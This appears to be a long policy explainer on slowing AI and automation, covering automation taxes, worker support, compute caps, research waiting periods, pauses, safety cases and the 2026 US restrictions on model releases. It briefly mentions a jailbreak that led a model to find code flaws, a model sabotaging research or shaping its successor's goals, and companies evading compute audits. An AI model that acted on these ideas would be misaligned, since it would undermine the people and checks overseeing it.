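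Lehr and Restrepo fitted the model to the automation of routine work in the United States after 1985. They estimated that only 2.7% of workers left routine jobs each year. These workers' incomes had fallen 12% by 2000 and did not recover until about 2025. The optimal tax on automation was 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995 and then declined, to 1% by 2020 in the least gradual scenario. With the tax, the affected workers would have been slightly better off instead of losing the equivalent of 1–3% of their welfare. A tariff was less effective against competition from Chinese imports, which did much more harm to the 1.6% of the workforce it affected. Those workers would still have had losses of almost 9% with a tariff of 5–10% in the 1990s, compared with 9.5–12% without it.

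The most important result for anyone considering a slowdown of AI itself is that Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slower technological progress in both cases, even if the government imposed no tax. A small tax deters only the uses that were barely worth paying for and raises revenue from the rest. Slower progress makes every use more expensive, including the most valuable, and raises no revenue. If the optimal tax is in place, faster progress always increases welfare in their model, because the government can reproduce any slower path by taxing.

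Holding back a frontier model is much more like slowing progress than like imposing a tax. It keeps the model from both a hospital that would use it to find prescription errors and a firm that would use it to save a few dollars per invoice, and it raises no revenue. However, the paper's result doesn't necessarily apply to AI. In its economic model, slower progress can increase welfare when the government does nothing else. This is more likely if the affected workers fall far behind, if they move slowly, or if the technology improves fastest at the start. Frontier AI may well meet the last condition.

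Their analysis also gives a reason to postpone reform. In the model, a government that plans to remove trade barriers may do best to keep them for a while and then phase them out. This amounts to announcing the reform in advance so that people can save and change jobs. People need to know the date for this to work, and a review that holds back an AI model for an unknown number of weeks doesn't give workers a date to plan around.

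*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) gives a different reason for slowing automation. Automation lowers displaced workers' incomes at once, while its benefits build up over years. Many of these workers can't borrow against future income to get through the bad years, so a dollar this year is worth far more to them than a dollar later. Firms have better access to credit and weigh costs and benefits over a longer period. Workers and firms therefore disagree about how to value the effects of automation over time, and only firms decide how quickly to automate (Beraja and Zorzi, 2023).

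The result is too much automation too soon, even by the standard of a government that cares only about efficiency. The remedy is again a temporary tax on automation. The working paper version of *Inefficient Automation* put the welfare gain at 4% and found important gains even where the government already provides generous social insurance. The published version assumes that the government cannot fully solve the borrowing problem through redistribution. The argument for slowing automation depends on this assumption, so it is weaker in countries that better support people in the first years after they lose a job.

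João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles studied taxes on robots for another purpose, to redistribute income from people whom robots help to people whom they replace. An income tax can do some of this, but it treats someone who earns little because a robot took over his work the same as someone who chooses to work less. A tax on robots avoids this problem because it raises pay only in the jobs that robots threaten. According to Lehr and Restrepo's summary, the optimal tax is positive during the transition and falls to zero once the generations of workers affected by robots have retired.

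Work by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo supports a more permanent tax on automation. They argue that the last tasks firms choose to automate add little to productivity but still displace workers, which leaves employment below its best level. They also find that cutting taxes on labour, or combining lower capital taxes with a tax on automation, could have raised employment much more than the across-the-board cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and 2018 did.

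Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) concerns misuse. In its model, firms adopt a productive new technology before anyone knows how much damage it might do, and society learns about the risk over time. Adoption should be gradual and start in the sectors where a mistake would do the least harm. If the possible damage grows with the technology's power, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly. This result gives the clearest support for holding back some uses of AI, but it doesn't depend on AI displacing workers.

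### Ways to slow automation or help workers through it

Governments have other tools than release delays, and most of them act closer to the worker:

| Measure | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Release delay | When job losses start | Blocks valuable uses too |
| Automation tax | How fast firms replace people | Hard to tell replacement from assistance |
| Layoff notice | How early people start looking | Misses vacancies that firms never open |
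| Bans on replacing people with AI | Whether firms can automate certain jobs | Covers few occupations, often with no end date |
| Wage insurance | Income after taking a worse-paid job | Creates no new jobs |
| Retraining | Which openings people can fill | Works only where employers are hiring |

*Taxes on automation.* The economic models assume that a government can identify automation, which was plausible for industrial robots but is harder with AI. A law firm, for example, may use one AI subscription both to help its lawyers and to avoid hiring paralegals. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes several proposals that handle this problem differently. One would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. This tax would be easy to collect from AI companies, but it would fall as heavily on a nurse who uses AI to write up her notes as on a firm that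 uses it to replace its clerks. Bills in New York would instead tax companies that replace workers, or withhold subsidies from them. These bills target job replacement directly, but officials would have to decide why a job disappeared, and a company could always attribute the loss to a reorganisation.

Economists including Acemoglu have also argued for taxing labour and capital more equally, so that the tax code stops favouring software over staff. This would not require a legal definition of AI. But it would be a lasting change, while the models of the transition support a temporary brake on automation.

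*Layoff notice.* The federal WARN Act of 1988 requires firms with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. In the queue example, if people could search as effectively during those 60 days as after them, total waiting would fall from 6 million person-years to about 5.4 million. That is a useful reduction, and giving notice hardly slows automation. But employers have so far adapted to AI mostly by leaving posts empty, and the law doesn't require notice for people they would otherwise have hired.

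Other bills are more about information than delay. Several states and the sponsors of the federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act want employers to disclose layoffs that result from AI. Disclosure wouldn't directly protect any job, but it could improve the poor data that every other measure depends on, if employers report honestly. They already have a reason to overstate AI's role to please investors, and a tax would give them a reason to hide it.

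*Limits on replacing people.* Some states have already passed such laws. In 2025 Illinois prohibited using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. California legally defined community college faculty as human. It also banned ads for AI products from using titles reserved for licensed health professionals, and Oregon passed a similar law for nursing titles. A 2024 California law requires human judgment when algorithms influence sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer pays for treatment. According to Brookings, a politically diverse range of states has followed. Bills in other states would protect truck drivers, teachers and media workers.

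Legislators passed many of these laws to protect patients and students, and they cover a small part of the workforce. Within that part they are stronger than any tax, since an employer can't pay to get around them. But if AI became better than people at a protected job, the law would keep the worse service in place until someone repealed it, whereas a temporary tax would expire on its own.

Limits on dismissal by algorithm regulate who decides to dismiss a worker, but do not prevent an employer from replacing her with AI. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Even under the act, a manager could have closed a whole department because AI could do its work, as long as a human made the decision.

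*Wage insurance* pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one part of the difference for a limited time. A worker who goes from $60,000 to $45,000, for example, might receive half the gap, or $7,500 a year. This suits the losses that Davis and von Wachter measured, much of which continue after people return to work. It also encourages people to take an available job instead of waiting for one like their last. If there are too few openings, however, wage insurance affects who gets hired but doesn't reduce the number of people without jobs.

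Retraining can raise the absorption rate if it prepares people for occupations that are short of workers. Brookings points to nursing and the building trades. It criticises the existing US system, which spends little on training compared with other advanced economies and gets poor returns. Former labour secretary Tom Perez popularised the phrase "train and pray" for programmes that teach a skill without checking whether anyone is hiring. Postponing a model could be most useful for retraining, because a course takes months or years and a worker who starts it before she loses her job has a salary while she studies. A government that delayed a model without funding courses would miss this benefit.

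### The record of help for displaced workers

Targeted support depends on identifying the people it is meant for. In Lehr and Restrepo's analysis, a government that could pay the workers displaced by a technology, and no one else, would have no reason to slow that technology. Taxes on automation are a second-best policy for governments that can't target payments this precisely.

The United States has tried to support displaced workers through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered longer unemployment benefits, retraining subsidies and wage insurance to people who lost their jobs because of imports. The programme has the longest history of any US programme for people displaced by a particular cause, according to Equitable Growth (2026), a Washington research organisation. Others were for farmers in the Great Depression and, later, coal miners and loggers. Officials had to certify that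 trade had caused each group's job losses, a costly and subjective process. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that payments under the programme rose by less than one cent for every dollar of earnings that workers lost to import competition.

Certifying that AI caused a layoff would be harder still. Imported shoes leave customs records, but a labour department would have no similar records to inspect when an AI model takes over a third of each job in an office. This is a reason to offer support regardless of why people lost their jobs. Such support would cost more because it would reach more people, but it would be easier to defend because people who lost their jobs for other reasons need help just as much.

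Unemployment insurance already works this way, but it was designed for shorter spells of unemployment. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, while the average displaced worker in the sudden version of the queue example waits three times as long. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping displacement would call for other policies as well. Office workers also earn more than the typical claimant, so benefits with a low cap replace a smaller share of their income. Litan (2026), in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, works out the details and costs of one alternative.

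### Acting now or waiting for a trigger

The most detailed recent programme for workers comes from a task force run jointly by the Special Competitive Studies Project and Nvidia, though Congress has enacted none of it. The task force's final report, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* (December 2026), makes 19 recommendations for governments and others to design or implement within 12 to 24 months. For workers, it proposes changes to unemployment insurance, adjustment assistance specifically for AI, paid residencies for people starting their careers, help with relocation, and learning accounts that people keep when they change jobs. An AI Prosperity Fund would help pay for these measures, but EconoTimes reported that the task force named neither an amount nor a definite source of money.

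None of the published recommendations would slow AI, and several would speed it up, such as subsidised AI accounts and usage credits for small businesses. A plan to help people adjust also suits Nvidia better than a plan to automate more slowly. The residencies could still help with a problem that a release delay would not address. As the task force warned, automation may remove the routine work through which junior employees learn, and companies hesitate to pay for training when the trainee may leave.

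The task force's most distinctive idea is to set thresholds in advance and start or expand support when labour market data cross them. The government would then avoid paying for a crisis that may not come, and would not have to pass a law during one. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), however, argues that uncertainty about the pace and size of job losses is no excuse for failing to pass policies that can help workers today. The two positions are partly compatible, because Congress could pass a law now whose payments begin later.

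The trigger would work better if it tracked hiring by age and occupation, using payroll records that reach the government within weeks. A trigger based on national unemployment would have missed the one group with clear difficulties so far, young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. One based on layoffs would have missed them too, because their problem is trouble getting hired.

Official statistics don't yet do this well. SCSP proposes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics run a partnership that combines data from companies, states and schools. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill Senator Jim Banks introduced on 3 December 2025, would fund standard tests of which tasks AI can do and forecasts of the effect on employment. The results would guide training and possibly assistance for displaced workers. congress.wiki's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025) records no progress on the bill after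 the day it was introduced.

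## Slowing training: compute caps, waiting periods and pauses

Automation taxes and wage insurance deal with models that already exist, but a government can also act earlier by slowing the development of new ones. It could limit the size of training runs or the computing power a company uses for research, or make the company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. It could also order developers to stop training, or let them continue only while they can show that training is safe. Many of the detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that thinks AI development should slow down by years. The group has also built a numerical model to estimate the effects of such measures.

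### Compute thresholds for training runs

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which a training run comes under a rule. The developer may have to report the run, for example, or get permission for it. For most language models the number of operations is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens make up its training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The Biden administration's 2023 order, which Trump revoked in 2025, set its reporting threshold just above that, at 10²⁶. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵.

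A training run of this size is hard to hide. One chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 2.6 million days to finish it, so a developer would need about 30,000 such chips to finish in three months. The United Nations (2025), in a brief on verifying frontier AI, points out that only a few companies have that much computing power. An inspector can check their reports against their chips and electricity bills.

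But compute measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a run just under the threshold would produce a model that once needed nine times as much. The government would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more and smaller companies, or accept that the threshold restricts less each year. Developers can also keep each run small by repeating reinforcement learning on an existing base model or by training a new model on a larger one's outputs. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends using a threshold as a filter to identify models that need a closer look by officials.

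A stricter government could limit how fast computing power grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how this would affect the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In its model, better algorithms come from experiments that need computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of task length. If task length had been doubling every six months, it would then double every twelve. By assumption, the model excludes the case that most worries people who want a slowdown, in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress hardly depends on more chips.

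### Caps on research computing

Large training runs use only part of a developer's computing power. Much of the rest goes into experiments, generating data and running AI agents that do research. An AI R&D compute cap limits all of this together. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out a version for the AI Futures Project in which a company keeps its chips running but moves them to other work. They illustrate it with invented but plausible figures:

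| Use of computing power | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company first measures its own compute use. It logs every job, with the chip-hours used and the person responsible, and converts hours on different chips into a common unit. Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs. Any work that improves capabilities counts towards the cap, even if it also helps safety. Serving customers also counts when the company trains on the results. The company publishes the totals, and an outside auditor checks them.

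In the longer web version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing these figures every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 projects from the side that does not count towards the cap. The company would pick the projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. A disguised project using a tenth of that side's computing power would appear at least once in 30 draws about 96% of the time.

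A company could cheat by running research on chips it doesn't log, renting computing power elsewhere, or labelling capability research as safety work. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. If that means 6% of all its computing power, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%.

The cap would apply from a fixed date, without needing a danger signal to trigger it. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would mean a one-year delay to the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of progress once AI does most AI research. They don't think a year is enough to make advanced AI safe, but want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

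A percentage cap also allows more research computing as a company grows. Moving from 66% to 15% cuts research computing by a factor of 4.4, but if the company's total computing power doubles every year, its researchers are back to the original amount in just over two years. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a fixed limit, such as 10% of what a company was spending on computing at the end of 2026.

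The AI Futures Project had earlier proposed minimums instead of a cap. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. A company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety research, so any advance in capabilities hidden there would go to its competitors. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether a project was really about safety.

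It is less clear that cutting capability research is the best way to free up computing power for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that can take this computing power from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers does not delay more capable models, and doing so early cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the baseline case, or from 25% to 14% if the danger was lower to begin with. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

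If Gan is right, most of the benefit of these proposals comes from doing more safety research and very little from slowing down. But the probabilities of catastrophe at full speed and the rate at which computing power turns into safety are both assumptions. If safety researchers lack time or ideas more than chips, a slowdown would help them more than the model implies. Larsen and Dean also want the extra year for negotiations, which more chips would not speed up.

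### Waiting periods

A waiting period limits which models a company may use for research without limiting the amount of research. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that after training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. The wait starts when training ends, and safety research on the new model can begin immediately.

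The company's other research doesn't stop during the wait, because its staff still have the previous model. To see how much time they lose, suppose the next advance would take W days of research without help from AI. The old model makes research s₀ times as fast and the new one s₁ times. If the company can use the new model immediately, the advance takes W/s₁ days. If it has to wait L days, it gets through s₀L days' worth of work in that time and does the rest at the higher speed, so the advance takes L + (W − s₀L)/s₁ days. The difference between the two is

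delay = L × (1 − s₀/s₁)

With a wait of 75 days, s₀ = 2 and s₁ = 3, the delay is 25 days per generation of models. The company loses only a third of the waiting time because the old model does two-thirds as much as the new one. If the new model were barely better, with s₁ = 2.2, the same wait would cause a delay of 7 days, and if it were three times as good, with s₁ = 6, the delay would be 50 days. The rule therefore slows a company most when its models are improving fastest. Amodei had this in mind when he compared a waiting period to the control rod of a nuclear reactor.

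A value of about 2 for s₀ is realistic. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. With s₀ = 1.7, the 75-day wait causes a delay of 32 days instead of 25.

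Delays add up over successive generations of models. If three new models raise the speed of research from 2 to 3, then to 5 and then to 10, the 75-day waits set research back by 25, 30 and about 38 days, or about three months in total.

The formula is only a rough guide, partly because it assumes that the company does the same work in the same order whether or not it has to wait. Managers could instead use the wait to run long experiments, which need chips more than a capable assistant, and save the tasks that suit the new model for later. The company would also keep receiving new chips, so the work it postponed would go faster. Both effects shorten the delay. The formula also doesn't apply if the wait is so long that the company finishes the whole advance with the old model (s₀L > W), in which case the delay is W/s₀ − W/s₁.

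Another simplification is that each model arrives in a single step, whereas developers often improve a model a little at a time. If the rule covers only "significantly greater" capabilities, a company might make many small improvements, none of which triggers a wait. A rule that covers every improvement is stricter and easier to define, and it means the company must always do research with a model that is at least L days old.

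Checking compliance with a waiting period requires much the same logs as a compute cap. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that auditors would have to make sure none of the company's internal jobs used the new model, including jobs on chips they had not been told about. Even then, the company could use a competitor's model or, if the new model was already on sale, someone outside could use it for research and pass the results back.

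In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a longer version, in which companies would use only models at least nine months old for AI research. They argue that this would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes replacing the fixed period with a rule that companies may use only publicly released models for their own research. A government that held back a release would then also hold back internal research. Brinton doesn't think this rule would slow development enough on its own, and it would give companies another reason to release models early.

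### How much time a waiting period would buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much Amodei's proposal would delay AI that fully automates AI research, so that human researchers no longer add much, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

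| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

Later milestones are delayed more because more improvements in research speed come before them, and each is subject to a wait. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. A law that began later or covered only major new models would cause a shorter delay.

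The two analyses share a model, so their agreement is weak support for either. The model depends heavily on assumptions about how good AI will become at judging research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant in which AI learns only slowly to judge whether an improvement on a test has any value in the real world. In that variant, AI that can do nearly all office work arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if AI learns this as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes. This one assumption changes the date by 20 months, several times as much as the waiting period does. The estimated delays could be more reliable than the dates, because each delay is a difference between two runs of the same model, but they are still rough.

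Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he had hoped for in September. Office workers would gain less than 3.5 to 5 months, because most employers adopt new models slowly.

### The companies' own pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused training in September 2026. At the start of that month Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace at AI companies were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. A company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses, and its competitors have no obligation to pause.

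On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, and that no safety or security incident was behind the decision. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*.

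EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reported that the delay covers only pre-training, not Anthropic's other research and development, and that the company moved technical staff to work on safeguards. As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on improving later ones.

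The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. The formula supports part of his complaint, because a wait can never delay a generation by more than the wait's own length. Over six generations, the 14-day rule would therefore delay progress by at most 84 days, and probably much less. Lifland views the experiment more favorably, partly because it would give companies and auditors practice with a waiting period they could later lengthen.

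*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Both can be right, because Amodei is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its competitors, while Lifland is estimating how much later dangerous AI arrives.

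The delay achieves so little in the model because research continues. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms and data and training their existing models. The new model will benefit from those improvements when pre-training starts in January, so it should be better than one started in November. The company loses only the extra help it would have had from getting the new model six weeks earlier. By the waiting-period formula, a loss of 2 to 3 days out of 42 means that this help would have made research only about 6% faster.

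Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. But even if the true figure were several times higher, the delay from pausing pre-training would be much shorter than the pause itself unless the company also slowed the rest of its research. The six weeks could still be worthwhile if they make the weights harder to steal, a benefit the estimate doesn't measure.

### Stricter pauses

A government could order a pause on all capabilities work. Lifland and colleagues suggest enforcing it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Any training would then break the rule, so auditors would not have to judge what the research was for. The group sees such a pause as a stopgap until a cap or waiting period is ready.

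A company could also pause without being ordered to. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a sensible pause would be conditional, with the company resuming if competitors did not follow. He offers this as a reply to the usual objection that the company would fall behind. During the pause, the company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability research too, and move those staff to alignment and products. It could define the pause to fit its own teams, which is much easier than writing one definition for a whole industry.

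Irving admits that this condition would require the company to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others had really followed, and companies don't usually base large decisions on evidence like that. Anthropic's delay had no such condition. When it ends depends on Anthropic's own safety work, whatever OpenAI or Google does.

A full stop is also hard to time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most valuable. A pause that comes too early stops progress while researchers have only weaker models to study, and may leave them no extra time later, when they need it. The paper instead proposes a limit that officials can adjust as they learn more, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate.

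### Tying training to proof of safety

Lifland quotes Amodei as favouring "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" if safety and security have not improved to match. The developer, an outside evaluator or an official would first measure what the model can do. If the model crossed a threshold, the developer would have to show that its protections were good enough. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has also argued for blocking internal deployment rather than moving computing power, mostly as part of a system based on risk assessments.

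Safety conditions are attractive because they give companies a reason to make their models safer. A compute cap slows a developer with excellent security as much as one with none, whereas a safety condition lets the more secure developer go faster. It also stops slowing anyone once researchers have solved the problem it addresses.

In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that their best guess at the ideal system was a limit on risk, as judged by independent assessors. Companies might then agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, because doing so would lower their assessed risk. The group's example was a limit of 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed just within that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%, so the choice of limit matters a great deal.

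Westover argues that governments should not yet rely on safety cases, which are organised arguments that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. In the system he criticises, outside auditors examine a company's safety case, and the company has to stop development if they don't find it convincing. His main objection is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. If auditors were strict, the rule would amount to an indefinite pause. Westover expects that strong commercial pressure would instead lead them to approve weak arguments, and companies would carry on as before with official approval.

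Westover would object even if the assessments were perfect. A system that checks only whether using a model would cause direct harm misses the danger that someone will steal the model or the methods behind it. It also lets companies continue at full speed until they are close to having to stop, and stopping may take longer than they expect. A promise to stop later is harder for other companies and countries to trust than a slowdown they can see now. As a temporary measure, he prefers a six-month waiting period, a limit on research computing, or both.

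A cap still requires difficult judgements. Auditors have to decide which experiments improve capabilities, and Larsen and Dean concede that they can't draw this line sharply. Somebody also has to choose the percentage, and can't do that well without some view of how dangerous AI is. But auditors can get better at sorting jobs by checking a sample, and a few mistakes only make the cap slightly looser, whereas one mistaken safety case could let a dangerous model through. A cap is therefore the better choice while risk assessment is as weak as Westover describes, though Amodei's approach would become more attractive as risk assessment improves.

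Both approaches need many of the same tools. To block a training run, a government has to know that the company isn't carrying it out in an uninspected data centre, and Lifland argues that this requires verified records of computing power. The two approaches can also be combined. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes setting risk thresholds for particular kinds of automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers and developing applications.

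*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favours combining a cap with a long waiting period, if politically feasible. The cap would slow research immediately, and the waiting period would have a larger effect later, when each new model speeds up research more.

### Rapid catch-up after a pause

Critics of pauses warn that chips and new algorithms accumulate while training is on hold, so progress afterwards could be faster and more dangerous than if training had never paused. People in the field call this build-up an overhang.

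Suppose a government bans large training runs for one year. Chip makers keep delivering, so a developer's computing power doubles, and its researchers find algorithms that are three times as efficient. When the ban ends, the developer can start a run that is effectively six times as large as it could have started before the ban. The public, and perhaps the developer's own safety staff, would go from familiar models to far more capable ones without seeing any in between.

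AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that developers would catch up rapidly after a restriction only if two conditions hold. The restriction has to end suddenly, because the government drops it or developers find a way round it, and developers have to be able to return to roughly where they would have been without it.

Governments can influence both. They can keep algorithmic improvements from piling up by slowing research as well as training, as a compute cap or a waiting period does. In the example, if research had also stopped for the year, the developer could start a run twice as large as before instead of six times as large. This buildup is Lifland's main argument against delaying training runs alone. He adds that unused improvements are worth stealing, so a company in another country might use them before the developer that discovered them is allowed to.

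Under a compute cap, a company can keep accumulating chips, but it shifts them from research to serving customers and could later shift them back. If a government abruptly abolished a cap that limited research to 15% of a company's computing power, a company that returned to 66% would immediately have 4.4 times as much for research. Raising the cap by about a third every quarter would spread that increase over five quarters. Customers would also need time to adjust, since they would lose much of the capacity they relied on.

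Even if developers caught up completely after a pause, dangerous AI would not arrive sooner than it would have without one, provided the pause did not speed up the work that continued. But catching up could shorten the time researchers have to study very capable models before still more capable ones arrive. If researchers learn most during that time, a year's delay early on followed by a rush may help them less than a few extra months later.

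## Restricting releases: government review, staged access and power to block

Compute caps and waiting periods for research were still proposals in December 2026. By then the US government had restricted releases by two companies, one through an export-control order and the other through a request, although no law gives it a general power to block an AI model.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

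Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals with one danger, the use of AI models to break into computer systems. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models have reached it.
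2. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies.
3. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government helps them choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary for developers. LaCasse reported in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* that an earlier version of the order would have given the government 90 days.

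The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. The order covers models based only on their hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking would fall outside it even if it was excellent at designing pathogens or could replace every bookkeeper in the country.

The order does not give anyone the power to block a release. Its section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence or advance approval for developing or releasing AI models. This statement grants no new power but leaves existing powers in place, so it is narrower than the bar on such requirements that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes. A later section preserves the agencies' existing legal authority, including the Commerce Department's authority over exports,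 which the department used ten days later.

### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to ensure that it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

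The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in which the user asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders have had only the company's account.

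The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The act lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one to cut off every foreign national from a product already in use. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

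The Commerce Department relaxed the order in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to named organisations and to its own foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

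In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. According to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Developers that decline a voluntary review now have to consider that Commerce might send them a similar letter.

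### Thirteen days of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

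- **24 June:** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted all the relevant parts of the government to have tested and approved it.
- **25 June:** Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as The Information reported.
- **26 June:** The preview began with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).
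- **26 June to 7 July:** CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions.
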